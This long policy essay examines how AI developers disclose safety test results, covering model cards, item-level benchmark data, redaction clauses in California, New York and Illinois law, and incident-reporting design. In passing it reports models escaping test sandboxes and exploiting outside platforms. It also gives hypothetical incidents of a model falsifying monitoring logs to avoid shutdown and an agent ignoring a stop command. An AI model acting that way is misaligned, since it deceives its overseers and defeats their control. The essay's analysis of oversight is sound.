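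Their worked examples show how missing details can hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which made o3 seem no better. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers later used their recommended version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably hit a ceiling.

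Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, which favors the model in that comparison. The same results could be described as "somewhat better than our last model" or "at least as good as an expert", and the two descriptions would probably lead an official to different decisions. For Opus 4, Anthropic reported a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons without giving an example, so readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

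All three reviewers had helped write STREAM, and three reports are a small sample. But the companies were among the most open at the time, so even a report that is much better than its rivals can answer fewer than half of a specialist's questions. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credited Anthropic's biological and chemical testing with a "high level of detail" and Google's with a moderate level, and found none for DeepSeek's R1.

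None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of how the company drew out the model's abilities, or the results that would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 gives a better account of how the company drew out those abilities, but its biology section still has no sample question, and it doesn't say what would have crossed CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that version 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2, but complains that its card also doesn't say what higher score would have crossed it. No team's plan in the new exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but without a threshold, a reader can't tell whether a 5 next year should cause alarm.

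Anthropic's claim about automated AI research has the opposite problem. The company set a numerical threshold, a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress because of AI. It said its internal measures didn't show such a doubling for Mythos 5.1, but the public version of its risk report omits many of those measures. According to Mowshowitz, who disputes the company's decision on that threshold, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. Because METR's estimate is so close to the threshold, the missing measures could easily change a reader's mind about whether Anthropic has reached it.

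The best-known survey of AI companies' openness is much broader. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each adequate disclosure. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall in the average doesn't cleanly measure growing secrecy, because the researchers changed the indicators and made several harder to meet (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

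The total score isn't much of a guide to whether a safety claim can be checked, because companies can earn points for publishing their water use and an organisation chart, and only a handful of indicators concern tests for risk. The findings on single indicators are more useful. For example, no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a high test score might partly reflect memorised answers. Using unpublished sequences, such as Dyno's, is one way to avoid this problem. Wan and colleagues also found that companies publish many risk tests but seldom give enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them.

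### A long card and a brief one

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 is about 210 pages long, with about 17 on chemical and biological tests, but it isn't self-contained. Readers have to find earlier cards for full descriptions of three of the tests and a separate risk report for a description of the safeguards.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is much shorter. Google says its cards are "intended to provide essential information", and it put the detailed assessment of severe risks in a separate report. That report covers weapons, hacking, AI research and harmful manipulation, and sets "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

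Google's arrangement works better for customers who want to know what Gemini 3 Pro is for, and for most journalists, while specialists can open the risk report. But Google may update a model card from time to time, and readers then have to check that the risk report still describes the same version. Both documents should carry the exact version number and the date of the newest test. Anthropic's arrangement avoids some of this problem but makes errors harder to find, such as the conflicting statements about snapshots.

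Headings are a poor way to compare model cards. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has sections on malicious use, loss of control, chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, many of which Anthropic's card also covers. A law that required developers to "address" those risks would treat the two documents alike, whatever the sections contained.

### Why developers keep cards short

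The most serious reason for withholding test details is safety, since a full description of a weapons test might tell an attacker which steps a model is good at. McCaslin and colleagues accept this, and recommend that the developer leave out the dangerous details, show them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the model card. Reed and colleagues add that a sample question can usually stay informative with the pathogen's name removed. Developers also worry that future models will train on published questions, but one example out of a few hundred reveals little of the test.

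Readers can rely on an outside reviewer's statement only as far as the reviewer's access allows. A reviewer who writes "We reviewed the developer's tests" may have spent a month with the raw outputs or an afternoon with some slides. Reviewers should state what they saw, how long they had, what they asked for and didn't get, and whether they agree with the developer's conclusion.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold information. A company's methods for getting the best out of its model may be valuable, and it can show those to the same reviewer. But rivals would learn little from the number of attempts or the identity of the comparison group. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can publish a great deal and stay in business. This is limited evidence about frontier companies, since IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and the index found that companies that do so were generally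 more open.

Developers also work under time pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, which critics said broke its public commitments. The report that Reed and colleagues scored is dated 27 June. SB 53 now requires the transparency report by the time of release, which could push developers to write less detailed reports. McCaslin and colleagues offer a three-page template to save time. The test software already contains much of the information the template calls for, such as the model version and the number of runs, so developers could export it automatically.

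Readability is probably the best argument for a short card. Mitchell and colleagues wanted cards that people could take in and compare, and few people will read 210 pages about each new model. To keep a card short, a developer could cut most of the description of a test before cutting the line that identifies which version of the model was tested.

### What makes a claim checkable

For each important safety claim, a developer could fill in a table about one page long and share the rest only with people who have a reason to see it.

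| Item | In the public card | For a regulator or outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence, with the threshold and a level of confidence from a fixed scale | The internal paper that argues for it |
| What would have changed it | Examples of results that would have crossed the threshold | Proof of when the company chose them |
| Model version | Exact version for each test, and which safeguards were on | Access to that version |
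| Attempts | How many, and whether the score is the average or the best | Every output and grade |
| Effort | Time, tools and computing budget; how often the model refused | Full prompts and code |
| Comparison | Who the people were, how many, and how their conditions differed | Their individual results |
| Contrary results | Every test the company planned, with a one-line result or the reason it dropped the test | The full results |
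| Example | One question and answer, without dangerous details | A random sample that the reviewer draws |
| Decision | The role of whoever decided, and any serious disagreement | Names and written objections |

Most of this comes from STREAM or the EU's model report. The list of planned tests needs some care, because developers can have good reasons to drop one. Anthropic plans to retire a test in which models design DNA fragments to evade DNA suppliers' screening, because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory. It announced this in the model card and still reported the result, which is a good example for other developers. If it had quietly removed the test, readers couldn't have known whether the test was flawed or the score was unwelcome.

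Companies will find the second row the hardest, because they may not know in advance which results would worry them, and a threshold that looks sensible now can seem silly six months later. Reed and colleagues therefore suggest publishing indicative results that the company can later revise. A developer could still override them, but it would have to do so in public. For CB-2, Anthropic might have written that it would reconsider if two experts rated the model's help at 4, or if generalist teams with the model matched specialist teams in three exercises out of four. Those numbers may be wrong, but outside experts could argue about them before the next model arrives.

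A regulator could pick one claim from each developer every year, without warning, and trace it back to the raw outputs instead of checking every table. Illinois's independent auditors could do the same. Because the developer wouldn't know which claim would be picked, it would have to keep the records for all of them.

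## Reporting benchmark results question by question

An auditor who traces a claim in a model card back to the raw outputs often finds a file of benchmark answers. The card usually gives only their average score, such as 82%. To judge that score, a reader needs to know how the developer produced it.

### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

A benchmark starts with a set of questions or tasks. Test software, often called a harness, puts each question into a prompt, sometimes after a few worked examples, and sends it to the model. A grader (a simple program, another AI model or a person) marks the answer. If a task has several checks, a scoring rule combines them into one grade. The harness then averages the grades.

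| Stage | Example of a choice | What a reader can't tell from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 700 on biology, 300 on chemistry | Whether the model is weak at chemistry |
| Prompt | Five worked examples first, or none | How much help the model had |
| Settings | A limit on the length of the answer | Whether the model ran out of room |
| Grading | Another AI model marks the essays | Whether the marker made mistakes |
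| Scoring rule | A task counts only if every check passes | How close the failures came |
| Averaging | One answer per question | Whether the model would answer the same way again |

These choices can matter more than the difference between two models. In 2023, users of a public leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower there on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared the software used to run the test and found that LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 with Stanford's HELM and 48.8 with a harness from the research group EleutherAI.

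For each MMLU question, HELM had the model write the letter of its answer, while EleutherAI's harness calculated how likely the model was to produce the full text of each of the four answers and chose the likeliest. The prompts also differed by a few words. Falcon 40B scored 52.7 and LLaMA 65B scored 48.8 with EleutherAI's harness, but with HELM Falcon scored 57.1 and LLaMA 63.7. Both models scored lower with EleutherAI's harness than with HELM, but some weaker models scored higher, so no simple correction would have reconciled the results. EleutherAI's contributors later changed the harness to match the original MMLU code, so a report needs to give the harness's version as well as its name.

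Scoring rules can have an even larger effect. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) collects results from 30 benchmarks for AI agents, including one with 1,000 legal tasks and about 60 checks per task. Agents passed every check in only 0.17% of attempts, but on average they passed 29% of the checks. A regulator would use the first figure to judge whether agents can do legal work unsupervised, and the second to judge how much they could help a lawyer who corrects their work. The choice of scoring rule made little difference to how the agents ranked, though only five agents took this test.

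### Two ways to gain two points

Suppose a new model scores 82% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions and the old one scored 80%. The averages would be the same whether the new model fixed 20 of the old model's errors and made no new ones, or fixed 110 and made 90 new ones.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired comparison, which looks at the difference between the models on each question. For question i, subtract the old model's grade from the new model's to get dᵢ. This is 1 for a fixed error, −1 for a new error and 0 for no change. If there are n questions and the average difference is d̄, the standard error of the gain is:

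SE = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

The standard error is roughly how much the gain would vary if the developer drew another 1,000 questions of the same kind. With 20 errors fixed and none added, the sum of squared deviations from the average gain is 20 × 0.98² + 980 × 0.02² = 19.6. With 110 fixed and 90 added, it is 110 × 0.98² + 90 × 1.02² + 800 × 0.02² = 199.6. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the gain.

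| Errors fixed | New errors | Gain | Paired standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 2 points | 0.44 points | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| 110 | 90 | 2 points | 1.41 points | −0.8 to 4.8 |

The first gain is clear, but the second could easily be luck, and the new model also fails 90 questions that the old one answered correctly.

A reader with only the two averages can't do this calculation. The usual substitute is to treat the two sets of results as independent, which gives a standard error of 1.75 points in both cases and makes even the clear gain look uncertain. The averages are compatible with any number of new errors from 0 to 180. For the same reason, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, warn that leaderboards can mislead when they rank models by average score without error bars.

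A developer could solve part of this problem by publishing the number of errors fixed and the number added. For right-or-wrong questions, the formula requires only those two counts and the number of questions. But an official who wants to know what the 90 new errors were about needs the questions themselves. If the two models come from different companies, nobody can count the changes unless both companies release their results question by question.

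Some of the 90 errors may also be due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that this variation typically adds more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions does. On a coding test with 164 questions, a typical pair of models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. Pairing the results reduces this to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each question reduces it to between 2 and 4. An item-level file should therefore include every run, so that readers can tell a consistent failure from a chance error.

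The file should also show which questions belong together. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of one score rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Without a column identifying each question's passage, a reader would think the score was three times as precise as it was.

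### A dangerous failure in a 99% score

Suppose two medical chatbots each answer 990 of 1,000 questions correctly. One makes ten small mistakes on unrelated subjects. The other gets all ten questions on medicine doses for babies wrong. Both developers can truthfully report 99%, but only the second chatbot needs an urgent warning.

The problem gets worse when a developer averages several benchmarks. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a model that scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.95 for fluency, 0.88 for coherence and 0.41 for factual accuracy, yet averages a respectable 0.79. They argue that for safety-critical uses the overall score should by default be the lowest of the individual scores, and that anyone who combines scores should at least state the rule they used.

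They also tried both rules on public results for 54 models on ten tasks. The five best models by average and the five best by lowest score had no model in common. The lowest score can also mislead, because one of the ten tasks is translation, graded on a scale where even good systems score far below 1. For some models, the lowest score may just be their translation score. The lowest score is also an aggregate, and it would still miss the baby-dose questions if there were only ten of them in a large medical benchmark.

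A breakdown by topic would reveal a failure on infant dosing questions if someone had made infant dosing a topic in advance. With results for each question, a paediatrician could group those questions afterwards.

### What item-level data has revealed

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that anyone who publishes a benchmark score should normally also release the questions, test conditions, answers and grades. Every test run produces this data, but people routinely discard it once they have the average. Without the data, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from a better model, easier questions or leaked answers. To show that release is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

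Question-by-question results can be used to look for bad questions. One method is to calculate, for each question, the correlation between models' grades on it and their total scores on all the others. A good question has a high correlation, because strong models tend to get it right and weak ones don't. One MMLU question had a correlation of 0.84, but others were close to zero or negative, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on these. These questions might be ambiguous, or the answer key might be wrong.

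MMLU-Pro, a harder, expert-reviewed version, also had such questions, but a smaller share of them. This comparison is rough because the researchers used a different group of models for each test. Many MMLU-Pro questions had also become very easy for the 72 recent models in the sample. A regulator who based a threshold on either test would want to know how many of its questions still measure anything.

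Their most striking example is a set of puzzles meant to test simple deduction. One puzzle states that sheep are afraid of mice and that Jessica is a sheep, then asks what Jessica is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the puzzles by which models tended to get them right, almost all the puzzles with the answer "wolf" fell into one group, and all those with the answer "sheep" fell into another. A model could apparently do better on some puzzles just because it tended to name wolves as frightening. Nobody could find this pattern from an average score, or from the questions without the models' results.

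The mix of questions can also affect which model looks best. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) presents BenchHub, which combines 54 benchmarks with 839,000 questions and labels each question by subject, skill and cultural focus. The researchers tested 15 models whose weights anyone can download. In 29.5% of the pairs, the model that did better on science did worse on art and sports. Pairs with similar overall scores had a median overall gap of 1.24 points, but a typical gap of 4.7 points within individual subjects.

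BenchHub drew 1,000-question tests from four different mixes of subjects, with 100 tests for each mix. A model's average score moved by 3.4 points in English and 5 in Korean, depending on the mix. For a hypothetical legal chatbot, a test with suitable questions ranked a different model first than a general mix did. However, the overall ranking mostly stayed the same, and some of the changes must be noise between models of similar ability. BenchHub also relies on an AI model to label the questions, and that model gets the subject right about 87% of the time.

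Question-by-question results matter when comparing a model's scores across languages. The English version of MMLU leans towards the humanities and social sciences, while 76% of the questions in a Korean counterpart are on science, technology, engineering and maths. A model that scores lower on the Korean test might be worse at Korean, or it might be weak at physics in every language.

### Two shared formats for results

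Researchers can pool results like these only after converting them to a common format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports finding 31 formats in a collection that covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. It proposes a single structured file with five blocks of information.

| Block | What it records | Why a regulator might need it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, and whether they developed the model | To see whether a company graded itself |
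| Model | Exact name, and the service or software that ran it | To tell apart results from different set-ups |
| Configuration | Settings such as randomness and length limits | To repeat the test |
| Results | Score, scale, whether higher is better, and error bars | To avoid reading 0.31 for toxic language as a bad result |
| Individual answers (optional) | Prompts, outputs and grades; tool use for agents | To do paired comparisons and find particular failures |

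Both LLaMA scores can appear in this format as valid results, with the harness beside each.

Batzner and colleagues also tested the format on old results. They reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared individual answers with Stanford's published records. On one benchmark, Pythia's official answers were blank, so all scored zero. The rerun produced real answers with low scores. Anyone who saw only the official average would have blamed the model for what was apparently a fault in the system that ran it. On another benchmark, the two runs used different questions even though they followed the same recipe.

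The format's main weakness as a legal standard is that it requires very little. The researchers accepted incomplete records so they could include results that were already published. When they gave each of the 31 sources equal weight, only 23% of records stated the randomness setting and only 27% named the service or software that ran the model. A regulator could adopt the structure but would have to make more fields compulsory, including the individual answers.

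A file like this is of little use to an official with ten minutes before a meeting. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a display for such readers that uses the same data. For each result, the display shows whether the record has the settings needed to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports of the same score agree. The default view uses plain sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." A specialist can switch to a view that lists the missing fields.

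It also identifies the exact test behind each score. A claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH", for example, refers to a 500-question version of that benchmark.

When Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 public results, 96.5% of the distinct scores lacked at least one basic setting. The true figure could be lower, because some of those settings may exist in papers that the automated collection missed. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model and benchmark combinations. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. On 180 combinations that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders supplied about 17% of the basic settings and developers supplied none.

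The cards can't show whether a test was sound. A developer could fill in every field for a benchmark with a faulty answer key, and readers would still need the individual answers to find the fault.

### What the law requires

No law requires Every Eval Ever, Evaluation Cards or any other common format for benchmark results. California's SB 53 requires only a summary of large developers' risk assessments, and reporting an average benchmark score would satisfy that requirement.

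New York came closer with the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025. It required developers to record and keep their test results in enough detail for a third party to replicate them, according to the National Law Review. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls the amended version of March 2026 a substantial overhaul that closely tracks California's law, which has no replication rule. But Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the core transparency requirements "remain largely intact". Even if the duty to keep detailed results survived, it doesn't require developers to publish them.

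The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but it is the only one of these regimes that routinely gives a regulator individual answers, through the random samples in each model report. Signatories also promise to give independent evaluators the test sets and past results, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The Commission could probably also demand a complete file.

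### Objections to releasing item-level results

Researchers' most natural objection is contamination, which occurs when a later model trains on the published questions and remembers the answers. Hugging Face replaced the tests on its leaderboard partly because some newer models showed signs of contamination, according to its post *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. Those questions were already public, so releasing the models' answers to them would have done little extra harm, but a full release could ruin a private test.

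*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that developers can use published questions to filter their training data. This works only if developers choose to do it, and a filter may miss reworded copies. The paper's other suggestions are stronger: holding back some questions, delaying the release, or limiting access to people with verified identities.

Held-back questions can help detect contamination. Suppose a benchmark's maker randomly publishes 500 of its 1,000 questions and keeps the rest secret. If a later model scores 90% on the published half and 75% on the secret half, the gap is more than six times its standard error, so contamination is a far better explanation than chance. However, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can see every question an outsider sends, including the secret ones. Signatories to the EU's Code promise not to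 store or analyse outside evaluators' test inputs without permission, but evaluators have to trust them to keep that promise.

Some questions, such as those on how to make a virus spread more easily, are too dangerous ever to publish. The obvious solution is to give only regulators access, but this makes suspicious questions harder to find. OpenEval's researchers could find them by calculating correlations across results from dozens of models, which an agency with one developer's file couldn't do. The agency would need several developers to run the same questions, and staff who know how to combine the files.

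Licences can forbid a developer to republish a benchmark's questions, so BenchHub records the source and licence of each question. Krsteski and colleagues left the original terms in place for everything they collected. A developer could also publish only its model's grades, numbered so that readers who have the benchmark can match each grade to its question. Copyright seems a weak reason to withhold the grades alone. Publishing the model's outputs is riskier, since a model often repeats part of the question in its answer.

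A developer that has to keep benchmark questions private could publish a hash of the complete results on the day it releases the score. A regulator that obtained the file a year later could hash it again and check that the developer hadn't removed any embarrassing answers. The developer should hash the whole file, or add a secret random string to each entry before hashing it. If it hashed each multiple-choice answer separately without the random string, anyone could discover the answer by hashing A, B, C and D and comparing the results. The public can't learn from a hash what the model got wrong, so somebody still needs access to the results themselves.

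File size is a problem mainly for tests of agents. A thousand written answers of 2,000 characters each take up about 2 megabytes, less than many photographs. Agents' transcripts can run to many gigabytes, but a developer could release the grades and settings for every run and keep the transcripts for an investigator. Converting and checking the files also takes work, but the developer has already paid to generate the answers. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning just the tests in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

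Regulators often want one number because a legal threshold needs a clear line and an official can't read 1,000 answers for every model. The policy specialists whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed also wanted clear takeaways because they had little time. Anyone with the item-level file can quickly calculate the average, or a different average if the law changes, but no one can reconstruct the file from an average. An agency could use the number for its first decision and the file when a score falls near the threshold or a company claims an improvement.

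A reporting format can give more detail than an average without including everything, so its designer can match the level of detail to the checks people need to do.

| What the developer releases | Tell a clear gain from an uncertain one? | Find a weak topic? | Find a wrong answer key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average only | No | No | No |
| Grades with coded question numbers | Yes | No | Only suspicious questions, if many models' grades are available |
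| The same, with topic labels | Yes | Yes, if the labels are fine enough | Only suspicious questions |
| Questions, answers, grades and settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For most benchmarks, the third row seems a reasonable minimum to publish, together with the test settings and a hash of the full file. Publishing that row reveals no questions and breaches few licences, and the data fits in a spreadsheet. Regulators should be able to get the fourth row. Topic labels may need to be vague for weapons tests, where even a list of the steps a model can complete might help an attacker. The benchmark's maker should assign the question codes, because if each company invents its own, nobody can compare different companies' models question by question.

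## Redaction, confidentiality and public statistics

Within legal limits, a developer decides who may read the documents it publishes. For incident reports, the agency that receives them mostly makes that decision.

### What developers may black out

Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, a frontier developer may redact a published document when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The clause covers published documents, such as the transparency report, and gives developers no right to redact the incident reports they send to the state.

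The duty to explain applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", which is a large exception. Suppose a developer removes a page from a model card. Readers who see the note "we removed the names of two pathogens to protect public safety" would know roughly what is missing. The note "we removed sensitive material for security reasons" would be true whether the page named pathogens or described a failed test, so an official couldn't tell from it whether to ask for the page.

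CalMatters (2025) describes trade secrecy as a common way for companies to avoid sharing information about their models. SB 53 doesn't make any office responsible for checking trade secrecy claims or give officials a right to read redacted text on request. The attorney general could seek the text in an investigation and could sue a large developer for up to $1 million over a document that breaks the rules, but would first need some reason to suspect the redaction.

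New York's clause, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), is nearly identical. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that an earlier version of the state's law let officials inspect redacted passages unless federal law protected them. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have given the attorney general an unredacted audit report on request, according to LegiPlex's summary. Neither power would have revealed anything to rivals or attackers as long as officials kept the text safe, so it is a pity that neither state kept its provision.

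The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same redaction clause, but from 2028 it also requires a large developer to show its independent auditor the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and forbid note-taking. State officials are entitled to see less than the auditor. The developer sends them a redacted copy of the audit report, and if they ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact it. Officials therefore depend on the auditor to notice unjustified redactions. The auditor must report material departures from the rules, which should include such redactions.

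In the EU, the public may see less than the regulator does, as with model reports under the Code of Practice. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect the trade secrets, source code and security information they receive. GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require developers to routinely share lessons from incidents with the rest of the industry.

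### Why nobody can request an incident report

Californians can ordinarily ask a state agency for its records. SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and whistleblower reports from that right. The Legislature said that making them public could endanger people or hamper the response to an incident. The exemption has no end date, although this reason is much less persuasive two years after an incident than during one.

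An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish their internal-use assessments. Amendments removed that requirement, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

| State | Who may read text redacted from published documents | Records exempt from public requests | First annual report on incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Nobody named in the law | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, whistleblowers' reports | 1 January 2027 |
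| New York | Nobody named in the law | Incident reports, including copies passed to other agencies; internal-use summaries | 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois | Independent auditor | The same as California, plus auditors' working papers and unredacted audit reports | By 1 January 2029 |

The New York entries on records and dates come from New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026).

An exemption lets an agency refuse a request, but it doesn't stop the agency from sharing what it knows. California's Office of Emergency Services may forward a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after it has "strongly" considered the risks to trade secrets and security. It isn't given the same permission to forward reports to other developers. If a report described a flaw that several companies' models shared, the office would probably have to write its own warning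 to the other developers, and the law doesn't require it to.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* compares model escapes with data breaches. California requires a hacked company to disclose the breach, but a company whose model escapes from a test has no comparable duty to tell the public. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. A journalist with no right to the records is even less likely than she is to find out whether companies are complying.

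### What California's annual report can show

The public will mainly get an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents the office has reviewed. The office must send it to the Legislature and the governor. The state's register of agency reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027.

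That first annual report may be almost empty. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped their tests and exploited flaws on outside platforms. State officials had already decided that the best known of these, the Hugging Face break-in, was below SB 53's threshold. The report could therefore omit all of them and still be accurate. That would be a poor result for a law that, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain, is meant to generate evidence for later policy.

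A year with several incidents might not teach readers much either. Suppose there are six frontier developers, and three of them report one incident each:

- During a test of hospital software, an agent changes a real patient's prescription and injures the patient. An engineer had connected the test to live records by mistake.
- An agent that controls a factory robot carries on after a stop command fails, and the robot injures a worker.
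- A model falsifies its monitoring logs so that its developer won't shut it down.

The year's figures, sorted by the law's own categories, are two losses of control and one deception. A legislator considering stricter rules for isolating tests can't learn anything useful from them, because they would be the same if both injuries had followed a failed stop command, or if one developer had been responsible for all three incidents.

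The office could add detail, but that would soon identify the company. For example, if two of the six developers sell to hospitals and only one of those was testing a new model at the time, mentioning both the hospital customers and the test would reveal which company it was.

| What the office publishes | What readers learn about the cause | Developers it could be |
|---|---|---|
| Three incidents | Nothing | 6 |
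| Two losses of control | Almost nothing | 6 |
| One loss of control in a hospital | Very little | 2 |
| One loss of control in a hospital, during a test of an unreleased model | That it happened in a test | 1 |

The last line identifies the company even though it doesn't mention the live records. This is hard to avoid when there are few incidents. Five industries, four causes and a yes-or-no field for internal use make 40 possible combinations. If all were equally likely, three incidents would each be in a separate row about 93% of the time.

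Other people often don't need the details that identify a company. The office could leave out the industry, date and product and publish only a list of causes, such as a test connected to live records, a failed stop command or falsified logs. Any of the six developers might have had any of these problems, and all six could check for them. SB 53 doesn't define "anonymized" or "aggregated", so a list like this seems to be allowed, as long as it doesn't reveal trade secrets or create a security risk. It wouldn't hide a company whose incident had already been in the news, but that company would have little anonymity left to protect.

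Readers would also need to know what the total includes. The office must review every report from a developer but can choose which reports from the public to review, so a single figure could combine three serious incidents with 50 complaints about chatbots. The three states' figures will also be hard to combine. A developer will often have to report the same event to all three, and if each state publishes only anonymous totals, nobody outside government can tell whether three reported incidents are the same event. The states could solve this by giving each incident a shared public number that doesn't identify the developer. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue more generally that transparency about AI incidents will be unreliable until there are standards for reporting and analysing them.

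The governor's November recommendations include wider incident reporting, which would make better statistics possible. If the office received 60 reports instead of three, more of its categories would include reports from several companies. But with only six developers, no category could cover more than six companies, so some risk of identification would remain.

### Who wants secrecy and who wants publication

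The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, makes the case for confidentiality in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It argues that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. The Forum would leave many near misses to voluntary channels and keep formal reports for more serious events. It also warns that companies will say less in a sharing group if taking part can trigger a duty to report.

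The concern about candour is hard to dismiss, because usually nobody else knows when a company leaves something out. Security is a good reason for secrecy while a flaw is still open to attack, but less so once the developer has fixed it. Trade secrecy seems the weakest reason to withhold an incident report, because a developer can explain that it connected a test to live records without revealing how it trained the model.

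The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, argues instead for publication, because companies have no "collective memory" of past failures and so repeat one another's mistakes. It credits aviation's safety record to the industry's habit of studying and archiving its accidents. Publication also lets outsiders notice what an agency has missed, as a surgeon did with the staplers whose failures the FDA had kept in unpublished spreadsheets.

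There is some evidence that reporting duties change companies' behaviour. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a 2023 study by Kesari of laws that make companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because the laws deterred unsafe practices. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches were 13.1% lower in states that closed this loophole. These laws required reports to officials, so the results are stronger evidence for accountability in general than for publication.

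A reporting system meant for learning needs people to admit mistakes, while one meant for accountability needs to identify who made them. The same paper says that systems with both goals are rare and suggests that governments may need a separate system for each.

### How aviation keeps its reporters anonymous

The best-known reporting system for learning from incidents is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1975. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send it accounts of unsafe events. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can punish these people, so it handed the system over to NASA, which can't punish them.

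The form has a separate strip for the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA's analysts can use to call with questions. They then return the strip as proof of filing and remove identifying details from the account before adding it to a public database. NASA passes on reports of accidents and crimes with the names attached, but the FAA can't otherwise use a report against the person who filed it. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. It may still find that the person broke a rule if it learns of the violation in another way.

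The system has received more than two million reports and has revealed hazards that no other source had picked up, but it can't measure how common those hazards are. If twice as many pilots report flying at the wrong altitude, pilots may have become more careless, or more of them may have heard that a report protects them. Removing identities is also permanent, so an analyst who thinks of a new question a year later can't contact the person who filed the report.

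This method would protect frontier developers much less than it protects pilots. There are tens of thousands of flights a day over the US, so an account of a badly flown approach could fit many crews. Most people in the field would recognise an account of the Hugging Face break-in even with the names removed. The method could hide which engineer reported a problem, but often not which company the engineer worked for. It would probably work better for the thousands of businesses that use AI agents, such as the insurer whose agent emailed a customer's file to a stranger, because many insurers could have made that mistake.

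### Delays, private sharing and tiered access

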